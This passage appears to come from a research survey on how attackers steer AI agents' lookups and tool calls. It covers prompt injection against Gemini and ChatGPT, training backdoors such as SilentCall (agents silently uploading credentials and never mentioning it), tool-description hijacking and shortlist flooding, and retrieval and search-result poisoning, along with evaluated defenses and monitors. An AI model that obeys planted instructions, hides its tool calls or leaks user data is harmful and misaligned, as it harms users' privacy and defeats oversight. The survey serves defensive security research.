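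This check comes closer to testing what the user wants, but it works only if the user understands the question. The attacker's text reached Gemini through messaging-app notifications and could control its next reply. The researcher made Gemini ask a harmless question alongside a permission request in a form the user would not notice or understand. The user said yes to the harmless question, and the check counted that as consent to the tool call.

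This apparent consent also gave the attack access to functions that persist after a conversation ends. In one demonstration, Gemini created a task that read the user's recent messages every evening, so a single misunderstood "yes" caused a lookup every day. A separate safeguard checked web addresses against Google's database of unsafe sites, but Gemini followed redirects from an approved address without asking the user again.

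SafeBreach reported the problems in August 2025. Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved classifier had stopped the reported attacks, and SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026. The classifier checks content for signs of an attack rather than relying on a user's "yes", but SafeBreach gives no figures on how it performs against attacks written differently.

### Hostile pages that the assistant finds by itself

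The attackers in the Gemini cases had to send something to the victim. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes an attack on ChatGPT that requires neither this nor a click from the victim. It exploits the fact that ChatGPT decides whether a question needs a web search. Tenable's researchers set up websites about obscure subjects, including a page about their own team, and waited for the search index to pick them up. When they asked ChatGPT an innocent question about the team, it searched the web, found their site and followed the instructions planted there.

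ChatGPT would have run that search anyway because the question called for one, so the attacker did not, strictly speaking, induce it. In Nawal and colleagues' identity, P(call) was already high, and the attacker only needed to raise the harm that followed a call. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen to real users, because hardly any other pages covered the subject. On a popular subject, the attacker's page would have to compete with many others to get ranked.

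OpenAI had tried to contain this danger by using a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to open web pages without access to the user's memories or earlier conversation. Tenable found SearchGPT very easy to manipulate, though it had no private data to reveal. But its output became part of ChatGPT's conversation, and on the next turn ChatGPT followed instructions in that output as if they belonged there. Tenable also used this route to get ChatGPT to save a memory that affected every later response.

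OpenAI fixed some of the seven weaknesses that Tenable reported. One let a link open ChatGPT with the attacker's prompt already submitted. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI improved its check on web addresses and added protections against automatic submission. Tenable names no fix for the attack that begins with an ordinary question. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists the memory attack as unpatched, but its timeline ends in March 2025. Tenable did most of the work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several attacks still worked on GPT-5.

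### Triggers placed by training

A backdoor puts the attacker's instruction in the model's weights instead of the text. The text then needs only a cue, which may look harmless, so a filter that searches for commands finds none.

Researchers first applied this idea to agents in 2024 with BadAgent. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), BadAgent trained agents to make harmful tool calls when a chosen phrase appeared in the user's request or in something the agent observed. The attack worked on an earlier generation of models, but when *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to two current reasoning models, it succeeded in only 1% and 0% of tests on unfamiliar code.

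*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, the closest work to an attack on lookups. The attacker publishes a model specialized in some subject, and the victim downloads it and runs it with access to stored user information and a web search tool. The trigger is a topic, which the model recognizes by one to five ordinary words that people use when they ask about it. Zhang and Pei tested three topics: livestreaming, Alzheimer's care, and AI coursework.

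Suppose someone caring for a parent with Alzheimer's asks such a model for advice. The model retrieves the user's stored details, as an assistant might do for good reasons. It then sends those details to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a search of medical documentation. The server returns relevant information, and the model gives a helpful answer. The induced lookup has given the attacker private data and put text the attacker wrote into the model's context.

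The researchers tested the method on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions with the cue and 5,000 general questions without it for each configuration. An activation counted only if the model both retrieved the user's details and then made the outbound request. With two or three cue words, activation averaged about 97%, and at most 0.3% of the general questions set off the backdoor. The general questions came from a broad collection of everyday prompts, so the low false activation rate doesn't show how often the backdoor would respond to questions on the same subject as the cued ones but without the cue words. People who downloaded a specialized model would mostly ask questions of that kind.

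In Kerkoporta, Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all of a model's additional training, publishes the model for use in coding agents and has no influence over it afterwards. The cue that triggers the harmful tool calls is in something the agent reads while working, such as a file, so the attacker also needs a way to place it there. These calls delete the user's files, leak the commands the user types or open the computer to remote control. None of them is a lookup, so the results are only indirect evidence about induced lookups.

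The researchers tested models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks like those used in training and on five real code repositories the models hadn't trained on. The attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of the familiar tasks. In the new repositories, its success rate averaged 33% to 63% when the attacker had poisoned a quarter of the training data and 84% to 95% when the attacker had poisoned half. In one experiment with 10% or less poisoned, the attack never succeeded in the new repositories. A backdoor that seems dependable in the attacker's tests may therefore fail in a victim's project.

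*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the system date as a trigger, so nobody has to plant or type one. The agents behave normally until the date reaches a chosen year, then upload the user's credentials each time they carry out a legitimate request. At the standard setting, with no randomness in the output, the agents never mentioned the upload in their replies. The base model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the researchers put the same call and result in its context.

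| Backdoor | What the extra call does | Model size, in billions of parameters | Activation with the cue | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-Reveal | Sends stored user details in a request that resembles a search | 7 to 20 | 94% to 99% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Kerkoporta, new repositories | Runs a harmful command | 4 and 9 | 33% to 95% | 0%, except 5% in one condition |
| SilentCall | Uploads credentials | 4 and 8 | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0% to 0.6% |

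(The Kerkoporta column for activation counts only attacks that achieved their effect.)

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that a backdoor can set off tool calls far more reliably than planted memories changed agents' later behavior in most of the earlier experiments.

### What detectors find

Standard benchmarks rarely contain the cue, so they don't reveal these backdoors. Back-Reveal lowered scores on a general conversation benchmark by less than 1%. After further training, the smaller Kerkoporta model outscored the clean original on one of two coding benchmarks (35.6% to 31.0%), which would give users a reason to choose it. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their poisoned models with a clean model trained in the same way, and scores on four safety and factuality benchmarks did not distinguish them.

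A monitor that examines each tool call before it runs was more successful. A small classifier ranks the calls by how dangerous they look, and a language model then reads the conversation around those ranked most dangerous and judges whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and falsely flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but falsely flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. However, all the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle others.

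A request that resembles an ordinary search is probably harder to judge than an upload of credentials. Zhang and Pei tested filters that inspect what a search returns, but not a monitor of outgoing calls. When the attacker's server sent back only relevant information, at least 98.8% of its responses passed the filters, which never examined the request containing the stolen data. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting which servers an agent can contact, inspecting what its requests contain, and preventing the same run from both reading private memory and contacting arbitrary servers, but they didn't test these measures.

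Anyone who has a model's weights can also try to provoke a backdoor before using the model. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their models ordinary requests without the cue and made the output much more random. At the highest randomness setting, the malicious call appeared in 2% to 4% of responses, compared with none in 12,000 trials of the clean model. Unlike a real tester, though, the researchers already knew which call to look for.

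Another test measures how far training has moved a model's weights. By one measure, the poisoned models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far from the original as the clean ones. The test requires training a clean model in the same way for comparison, which a company that hosts models might be able to do but an ordinary user could not.

Syros and colleagues report no test of a detector, but one of their experiments shows that a tester who runs a model in a simplified environment could miss a backdoor that works in the full product. They made the backdoor depend on a particular tool that one coding program offers. With that tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of tests on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. Without the tool, or in a different coding program, it never succeeded, even though the cue was present.

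### What removes them

An injected instruction normally lasts as long as the conversation that contains it. It lasts longer if the agent copies it into memory or schedules a recurring task, as Gemini did, but the user can then find and delete that memory or task. A vendor that runs the assistant on its own servers can also change the safeguard for all users at once.

A backdoor lasts as long as someone uses the weights, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Deleting conversations and memories does not remove it, and ordinary further training may not either. When Syros and colleagues gave their models more training on harmless coding tasks, the attack's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger.

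Backdoors planted much earlier, in the text used for a model's initial training, can also survive all the later stages that turn the model into an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) showed this by poisoning 0.1% of that text. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor activated about 92% of the time when the cue was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, but only 10% of the time when the cue was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. With far less poisoned text, the inserted cue still worked in 1.4% of tests. Here too, the agent ran a harmful command rather than a lookup.

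Training aimed at removing backdoors works better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for defenders who don't know the attacker's cue. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the attacker's cue began to set off the defender's action instead.

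The second step removed nearly all the rest. After it, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 listed runs. In the example examined, the model's inner layers still showed signs of recognizing the cue, although the model no longer acted on it. Backdoors installed together were harder to erase in the first step, which removed about 36% of them instead of 56%. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and a defender who doesn't know the cue can't confirm that the cleaning worked. Replacing the model with one from a trusted source is a more reliable fix.

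The two kinds of attack also require very different access. An attacker can inject an instruction just by sending an email or publishing a page, but the agent may ignore it and the vendor may block it. Planting a backdoor takes more work, because the attacker has to poison training data or persuade people to adopt a model, and it reaches only the users of that model. Someone using a commercial assistant therefore has more reason to worry about injected text, while someone running a downloaded model has to consider both attacks. Checking the agent's weights isn't enough in that case, since an attacker can put the backdoor in a separate retriever, as Xu and colleagues did.

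### Training a model to skip lookups

All these backdoors add a tool call. An attacker might instead want to train a model to skip lookups when a cue appears. No AI preprint seems to describe a model trained to do this. Syros and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which poisoned agents used different tools or took extra steps while still giving the expected answer, but those attacks changed the agents' calls rather than removing them.

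Models sometimes skip tool calls they need even when there is no attack. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the term "tool suppression" for cases where a model can use a tool and identifies it as necessary for the task, but answers directly when it must also follow a strict output format. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Cheng and colleagues found, and it means a missing lookup alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

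Two of the methods that detected SilentCall, the monitor and the test with more random output, would be of little use against a model that skips lookups, because both rely on detecting a malicious call and there would be none. Comparing the model's weights with those of a clean model doesn't require a malicious call, but Pallakonda and colleagues tried this only on models that add one. To detect skipped lookups, a tester would have to know which tasks need a lookup, run them under varied conditions and count how often the model makes one.

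## Steering which tool the agent consults

An attacker who can't change whether an agent looks something up may still be able to change which tool it consults. Publishing a tool with a well-written description can be enough, without a backdoored model or a message to the victim.

### From catalog to call

Suppose the shop's agent can choose from thousands of tools instead of one. Their descriptions would take up too much of the model's context, and models choose less accurately from a long list. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), a model picked the right tool 81.7% of the time when given 10 tools and 62.5% of the time when given 40.

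Agents with large catalogs therefore choose in two stages. A retriever compares the request with every tool's name and description and shortlists the k best matches. The model then reads the shortlisted descriptions and picks a tool. A tool has to get through both stages to receive the call:

P(chosen) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen | shortlisted)

The same short text, written by the tool's author, affects both probabilities. It serves as both documentation and advertising, since the model relies on it to learn what the tool does and the author benefits from each call. A description that calls a tool accurate and up to date may be honest and useful, but the model usually can't check whether it is true.

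Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside developers offer tools to any compatible agent. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish between malicious tools that take another tool's calls by using a similar name and those that do so by making promotional claims in their descriptions. The agent sees only what the tool returns, so a malicious tool can give the expected answer while also copying the user's data. It can also give a false answer, which the agent may accept as the result of its lookup.

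### Competing for the call

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, studied an attacker who knows what kind of task to target but can't see the catalog, the retriever, the model, the length of the shortlist or any real request. The attacker publishes a single tool, which the researchers added to catalogs of 199 and 9,650 genuine tools. For each catalog, they chose seven tasks and sent 100 differently worded requests per task. They tested two versions of the attack, called ToolHijacker, on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The malicious tool received 70% to 100% of the calls, depending on the model, catalog and version.

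A smaller experiment with GPT-4o and one task shows how the two stages combine. The malicious description has a part that matches the request and a part that sways the model, and the researchers tested each part alone:

| Description | Shortlisted | Chosen | Chosen if shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Only the part that matches the request | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the part that sways the model | 65% | 63% | 97% |

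(The last column divides the second figure by the first.)

Five standard types of injected command were much less effective against GPT-4o. They directed only 0.43% to 32.14% of calls to the attacker's tool, mainly because the retriever seldom shortlisted text that had little to do with the request.

ToolHijacker also transferred between models. The researchers developed one of its two versions on each of the eight models in turn, then tested each result on all eight. On the single task tested, the agent chose the attacker's tool in at least 70% of calls in every pairing. The other version was less reliable, with the rate falling to 34% in one pairing.

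In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary tool provider who wants more business and can see all the competing tools, a sample of user requests and statistics on how often agents call each tool. The tests covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five suitable tools for each. There was no retriever, so the agent always saw all five. The researchers also tried adding the same few sentences of praise to every promoted tool.

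| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

An agent choosing at random among five equally good tools would give each one 20% of its calls. When one tool's share rises to 81.6%, the other four average 4.6% each, so together they lose about three quarters of their calls without any change in their quality. With Llama-3.1-8B, the other four still average 16.5% each.

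Sneh and colleagues found that the models strongly preferred some tools even before the attack. In one test, two tools that were identical except for a final number in their names were chosen at very different rates. The 20% baseline doesn't reflect these preferences, because the shares of five tools average 20% even if a model always picks the same one. The attack rates are slightly optimistic, because each is the best result from up to ten rewrites of the description.

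Fixed praise beat the tailored descriptions on every model except DeepSeek, so an attacker may not need much skill. ToolTweak still reached a selection rate of about 60% without access to user requests or competing tools, compared with about 80% with full information. How well descriptions transferred between models depended mostly on the model under attack. DeepSeek chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time regardless of which model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama mostly did so 20% to 40% of the time.

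*Spoofing the Toolbox* tests newer models and an attacker who again has no access to the target agent. The attacker copies the function of a genuine tool and writes a description that reads like an ordinary one. The agent sees 10 or 20 tools, including the original and the malicious copy. On Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers used to develop the attack, the copy received about 88% of calls with 10 tools and 80% with 20. On four models not used in development, it received an average of 81.91% of calls with 10 tools, ranging from 74.46% on an older Qwen model to 92.13% on GPT-5.

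In this test, a plain copy of the genuine tool should receive about half the calls by chance, rather than the tenth that the number of tools suggests, because usually only the genuine tool and its copy suit the request. One of the comparison attacks is close to a plain copy, as it only adds a marker for emphasis to the genuine description, and it received 48.22% and 44.60% of calls on the two sets of tools. The 88% is therefore an increase from roughly 50%. When three genuine tools suited the request, the malicious one still received 75.88% of calls.

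### Crowding out the legitimate tools

All these attacks leave the genuine tools available. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attacker who fills the shortlist with their own tools so that the agent doesn't see the genuine ones. The attacker publishes many tools in an open catalog, where an account may be free. They can't see the retriever or the genuine tools, but they can write requests typical of the task they're targeting.

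A genuine tool drops off a shortlist of k tools when at least k planted tools match the request better. Suppose the shop's retriever shortlists five tools, and the genuine policy database has a similarity of 0.60 to the employee's question. If four planted tools score higher, the database ranks fifth and the model can still choose it. A fifth planted tool scoring 0.61 pushes it off the list. The agent then can't consult the database, however well the model resists persuasion.

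Jawad and Brunel tested this on a catalog of 11,759 genuine tools, with ten tasks and requests that they had not used to build the attack. An average of 145 planted tools per task, about 1.2% of the catalog, filled all five places for 91% of requests. Three GPT models called one of the attacker's tools for 94.6% to 96.1% of requests.

Results with fewer planted tools are less consistent. With 30, the attacker filled the shortlist for 84% of requests in one experiment, but the paper's breakdown by task averages about 41%. The agent still called a planted tool for about 92% of requests in the first case and about 79% in the second.

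ToolFlood keeps the agent from consulting the genuine tool and usually gets it to consult the attacker's tool instead. The experiment measured only which tool the agent chose, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done with a false result.

The researchers compared six defenses with 100 planted tools and GPT-4o:

| Defense | Shortlist completely filled | Attacker's tool called |
|---|---|---|
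| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Matching keywords as well as meaning | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Favoring variety in the shortlist | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Taking the publisher's reputation into account | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The filter found nothing because the planted descriptions contain no commands. Favoring variety often brought a genuine tool back onto the list, but the model still tended to choose a planted one. The limit of two tools per publisher worked best, but it was tested only against an attacker with a single account. With three accounts, the attacker could fill all five places again, so the limit helps only if new accounts are hard to get. The reputation test relied on a similar assumption, because the attacker's tools had a low score from the start.

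### Which tool, and whether any

Most of these results show which tool an agent picks once it needs one, but they don't address tool admission, which here means whether a persuasive description would make an agent consult a tool when it would otherwise have answered from what it already had.

ToolHijacker's tests can't answer that question because the prompt required the model to choose exactly one tool. In ToolTweak's tests, the five tools' average shares were each close to 20% even without an attack, so the models called one of them for nearly every request. The overall call rate therefore had almost no room to rise. *Spoofing the Toolbox* allows for "no tool" as an outcome, but its main results count only how often the model chose the malicious tool.

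Jawad and Brunel found that adding 100 planted tools made the agent slightly less likely to call any tool. The share of requests with no tool call rose from 0.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.0% to 7.0% for GPT-4o. Every request had a matching genuine tool, so these figures are weak evidence of how planted tools would affect questions that a model would normally answer without a tool.

A test of tool admission would need such questions. Researchers could offer the agent one optional search tool, change only the tool's description, and count how often the agent uses it. With no competing tool, a flattering description could raise that count only by convincing the agent that searching is worthwhile.

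### Defenses that examine the description

To make tool descriptions less persuasive, a defender can have a model rewrite them in neutral language before the agent reads them. Sneh and colleagues found that this paraphrasing lowered ToolTweak's selection rate from 81.6% to 48.6% on DeepSeek, but only from 73.6% to 63.3% on GPT-OSS. It worked better against fixed praise, lowering the selection rate on Grok from 89.4% to 22.7%. When the attacker developed new descriptions against the defense, the rate rose to 59.7% on DeepSeek and returned to about the undefended level on Llama and Qwen. The defense also left tool names unchanged, although names alone can affect which tool the agent chooses.

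Perplexity filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly, which tends to include garbled or out-of-place text. They caught few attacks because the malicious tool descriptions were fluent. Against ToolHijacker, a filter that scored whole descriptions missed all seven malicious ones in three of four tests and six in the fourth. Scoring short stretches of text instead still missed four to seven. ToolTweak's descriptions were on average more predictable than genuine ones, so a stricter filter would mostly reject genuine descriptions. ToolTweak's were also longer, and Sneh and colleagues found that length and perplexity together separated most of them from genuine descriptions, but did not test a filter based on both.

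Other defenses look for commands or train the model to ignore them. Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on models trained with two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, and the models still chose the attacker's tool 87% to nearly 100% of the time. In tests by Dai, Sun and Tao, an AI detector flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions but none from their own attack. People who ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6) had similar difficulty, giving the new attack an average rank of 4.00 and the genuine description 4.03. Some agents show users a tool's description and ask for approval before calling the tool, which is unlikely to help if the description looks normal.

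A length limit is simpler and can work against attacks that need a lot of text. In *Subverting Tool Arguments* (November 2026), Dai, Sun and colleagues tested an existing attack whose descriptions had a median length of 304 tokens, 40 times that of genuine ones. A length limit cut the attack's success rate from 81.2% to 31%. The sample appears small, since these percentages match 13 and 5 successes out of 16.

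An attacker can get around such a limit by writing short descriptions. Those written for the same paper averaged 70 tokens and succeeded 93.8% of the time on average across six models, according to its table (its text gives 95.32%). They would easily pass OpenAI's limit of 1,024 characters, or about 250 tokens. A length limit would probably do little against ToolHijacker either, because its descriptions were about as long as genuine ones.

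In this experiment, an attack succeeded only if the agent called the targeted tool with a value the attacker wanted, such as the path of a different file from the one the user meant. On another benchmark, where users stated the exact value themselves, the new attack's average success rate was 63.8%. Specific requests may therefore protect against manipulation of the value, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from choosing the wrong tool.

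### Separating tools during planning

A tool's description can also affect calls to other tools, because the model reads all the available descriptions together. One description can include an instruction to use another tool first, and this works even if the agent never calls the tool with the malicious description. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, studied this attack on 97 tasks after altering about 40% of the tools' descriptions. The attack adds a call that the user's task doesn't need, so it is closer to an induced lookup than competition between similar tools is. However, the added calls were actions such as sending money or forwarding emails, not lookups.

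Their defense, Tool-Guard, still lets the model read tool descriptions while it plans, but can keep some of them apart. All tools begin in one group. When the model proposes a call, another model checks whether it fits the user's request and the steps completed so far, and whether its inputs come from the user or an earlier result. The checks don't include tool descriptions, so a malicious description can't directly influence them.

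If the call fails a check, Tool-Guard blocks it and moves the tool the model tried to call into a second group. The model then plans the next step separately for each group. The moved tool may be harmless, and the agent can still use it if the task requires it. But the model now considers it without seeing the descriptions in the other group, one of which may have prompted the bad call.

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard lowered the attack success rate from 10.31% to zero. The strongest attack designed to evade it succeeded in 15.45% of tasks without the defense and 2.06% with it. In a separate test without attacks, an agent with Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as much text as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

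Most of the protection comes from the checks. When the researchers tested GPT-4o with the checks but without the separate tool groups, the attack success rate stayed at 2.06%, but the agent completed only 55.67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.16% for the full system. Separating the tools mainly helps the agent continue its work after the software blocks a bad call.

Tool-Guard would probably not stop an agent from calling a tool just because of its flattering description. If a user asks about the weather and the agent calls a malicious weather tool with the user's city, the call fits the request and its input comes from the user. It would pass both checks, because they test whether the call makes sense, not whether the tool's provider is trustworthy.

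## How attacker-controlled pages reach an agent and end its search

Once an agent has picked a search tool, even an honest tool can return a page that an attacker wrote. The page misleads the agent only if three things happen. A search engine or retriever has to rank the page high enough to return it, the agent has to read it, and the agent has to believe it:

P(misled) = P(ranked) × P(read | ranked) × P(believed | read)

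Most experiments measure one or two of these stages and take the rest for granted. Suppose the shop's agent searches the web to find out whether a manufacturer has recalled a laptop battery, and an attacker has published two pages that falsely deny the recall. With invented probabilities:

| Page | Ranked | Read if ranked | Believed if read | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive but poorly ranked | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
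| Well ranked but unpersuasive | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

The persuasive page would have a success rate of 60% in a study that put it straight into the model's context, and 4% in a study of ranking alone. The other page would score 5% and 90%, yet it misleads the agent almost twice as often. Therefore, success rates from different stages can't be compared.

An agent that searches repeatedly gives each page more chances to appear in its results. If the persuasive page had a 4% chance of appearing in each of ten independent searches, it would appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Real searches on one question return overlapping results, so the figure would probably be lower.

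### Getting into the results

Experiments on injected instructions often skip the ranking stage, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the hostile one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested ranking in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They took 100 ordinary questions per collection, added one hostile text for each question and checked whether the retriever returned it among the top five results.

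Text that contained only the hostile instructions never reached the top five results. When the attacker added a short string of words fitted to the expected question, the text reached the top five for nearly every question in seven of the collections. Two others, MS MARCO and ArguAna, were harder, but longer strings usually raised the success rate above 80%.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, because the hostile text has to rank above the fifth-best match. On MS MARCO, that document's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. Questions that few genuine documents answer well are the easiest to target, which fits Tenable's choice of obscure subjects for its test of ChatGPT.

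These rates are for an attacker who knows the question and can query the victim's embedding model. Text prepared on a different model often did worse, and with one pair of models the retriever returned it for only 10% of questions. The results apply more directly to mailboxes and company document collections than to the open web, where search engines weigh links, reputation and freshness as well as similarity.

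Attacker-written text could do serious damage once it appeared in the search results. In one workflow with several cooperating agents, a single email led GPT-4o to run code that leaked the user's security keys in about 80% of trials.

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured whether a hostile page ranked highly separately from whether an agent obeyed it. They wrote pages that contained an instruction and used search-spam techniques, such as filling the title with keywords, then added them to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. In 1,200 tests per retriever, the hostile page reached the top ten 84.5% to 94.1% of the time. A filter that scored each page for relevance, signs of spam and instruction-like wording cut this to 13.8% to 15.8%, and wrongly held back about 0.6% of clean results. However, the filter was trained on the same four kinds of page used in the tests,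 and no attacker adapted to it.

A follow-up tested whether models obey such pages, using 104 cases selected because the page ranked in the unfiltered top five. The filter removed 83 of the 104 pages. Two small models, each tested with two prompts, read the results. The researchers confirmed no case in which a model carried out the planted instruction, with or without the filter, but four cases in each condition remained unresolved.

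The follow-up found no confirmed hijacks, so it can't show that the filter prevents them. It is also weak evidence that the models were safe, because they answered only 38% to 52% of the ordinary questions correctly and may not have been capable enough to carry out some of the instructions. Zhou and colleagues also finalized the scoring rule after looking at preliminary labels.

An attacker can instead alter genuine pages so that retrievers miss them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Someone Hid It!*. Their attacker can read a document and make a small addition to it, as a Wikipedia contributor or a forum commenter can, but doesn't know the user's question, the retriever or the rest of the collection. The addition shifts the document's embedding away from its topic, so the document no longer matches questions on that topic well. The paper reports that the same addition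 worked against several retrievers. An agent affected by this would still search, and its log would look normal, but the results would be missing the page that could have corrected a false claim. ToolFlood similarly keeps genuine tools off the shortlist.

### Getting believed

The study of search agents by Chen and colleagues begins where these experiments end, with pages that promote the attacker's product or service already in the results. The 44 tasks concerned health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced one or three of the ten search results. Averaged over the 13 models, answers endorsed the product or service at these rates:

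| What the attacker planted | Average endorsement | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in one page | 0.3% | 0% to 2.3% |
| A false claim only in the search engine's summary of a page | 1.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Hidden false facts in one page | 2.4% | 0% to 18.2% |
| One page that looks institutional | 14.2% | 0% to 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 0% to 72.7% |
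| An institutional-looking page and two others that cite it | 37.2% | 0% to 75.0% |

The last two attacks used three pages and the others only one, so the number of pages could explain the difference. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the same institutional page two or three times had almost no effect. When the pages seemed to come from different sources, endorsement rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Rank decides whether a page reaches the agent, but it seems to matter little after that, since the pages' positions among the ten results made no significant difference.

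A low endorsement rate can understate an attack's influence. In the strongest attack, 15% of the answers that didn't endorse the product still moved noticeably toward the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its judgments in a sample.

Among three of the more resistant models, searching more did not make a model safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.31 searches per task and never endorsed the planted product. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.36 and endorsed it in 0.8% of attacks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.90 and endorsed it in 9.1%. Claude often identified the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results, whereas GPT-5.4-mini seems to have relied mainly on its parametric knowledge.

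Disbelief can also make an agent less useful. In a separate test, users asked for help choosing an add-on for OpenClaw. When the attacker planted three pages about an invented add-on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it in all ten cases and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten. When the search results contained no planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time and Claude never did. In eight of those ten cases, Claude wrongly denied that OpenClaw or the relevant kind of add-on was real.

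### Stopping on the first page

A page can also affect whether the agent keeps searching. In the simple model of that decision, finding an acceptable answer lowers the expected gain from another search, so whoever controls what the agent reads first can influence when it stops.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) studied this in nine simulated online marketplaces. In each task, the user states some requirements and preferences, and exactly one product satisfies them best. The agent shops in two versions of the same marketplace, with the same products at the same prices. One version presents the catalog neutrally, and the other uses eight common sales practices, such as sponsored placement, countdowns and fees that appear late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales practices.

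To isolate the effect of position, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 afterwards. Purchases rose from 0 to 48. Most agents had looked at the product in its normal place and rejected it, so the slot must have affected more than whether they saw it. They may have compared it with fewer alternatives after the move.

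The clearest failure came in a catalog of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs of the neutral version. In all 50 runs of the other version, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Each page held about 24 products, so the agent had seen roughly 1% of the catalog.

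Stopping early is sensible if the first results are a fair sample or if the marketplace sorts them by what the user wants. The agents didn't check whether either was true. They stated that they had searched enough in many runs that ended badly, as well as in runs that ended well.

An agent can also skip a check on a product it has already found. In another experiment, the search results showed the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6-Terra made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the product with the misleading price in the search results. More reasoning helps in smaller catalogs. With about 70 products per task and all eight practices in use, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 51.7% at low reasoning to 90.0% at high reasoning.

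### Search as a process that can end too soon

*DRNOISE* (2026) defines the stopping decision mathematically and tests it on research agents. For each of 100 questions, the agent must piece together the answer from business records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no single document names it as the answer. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document, such as a trade review, that names the wrong supplier.

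The model begins when the agent has seen the false answer but nothing that disproves it. After each search, the agent either searches again or stops. Let τ be the number of further searches it makes before it stops, and let T be the number after which the records it has seen rule out the false answer. The agent obtains a refutation if T ≤ τ. If r is the probability of that, then

P(false answer) = (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

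Here d₀ is the chance that the agent gives the false answer if it stops without a refutation in its context, and d₁ is the chance that it gives the false answer if it stops with one. Refuting the false answer can take much less work than finding the right one. For example, a single late delivery rules out the wrong supplier, but identifying the right supplier takes many records.

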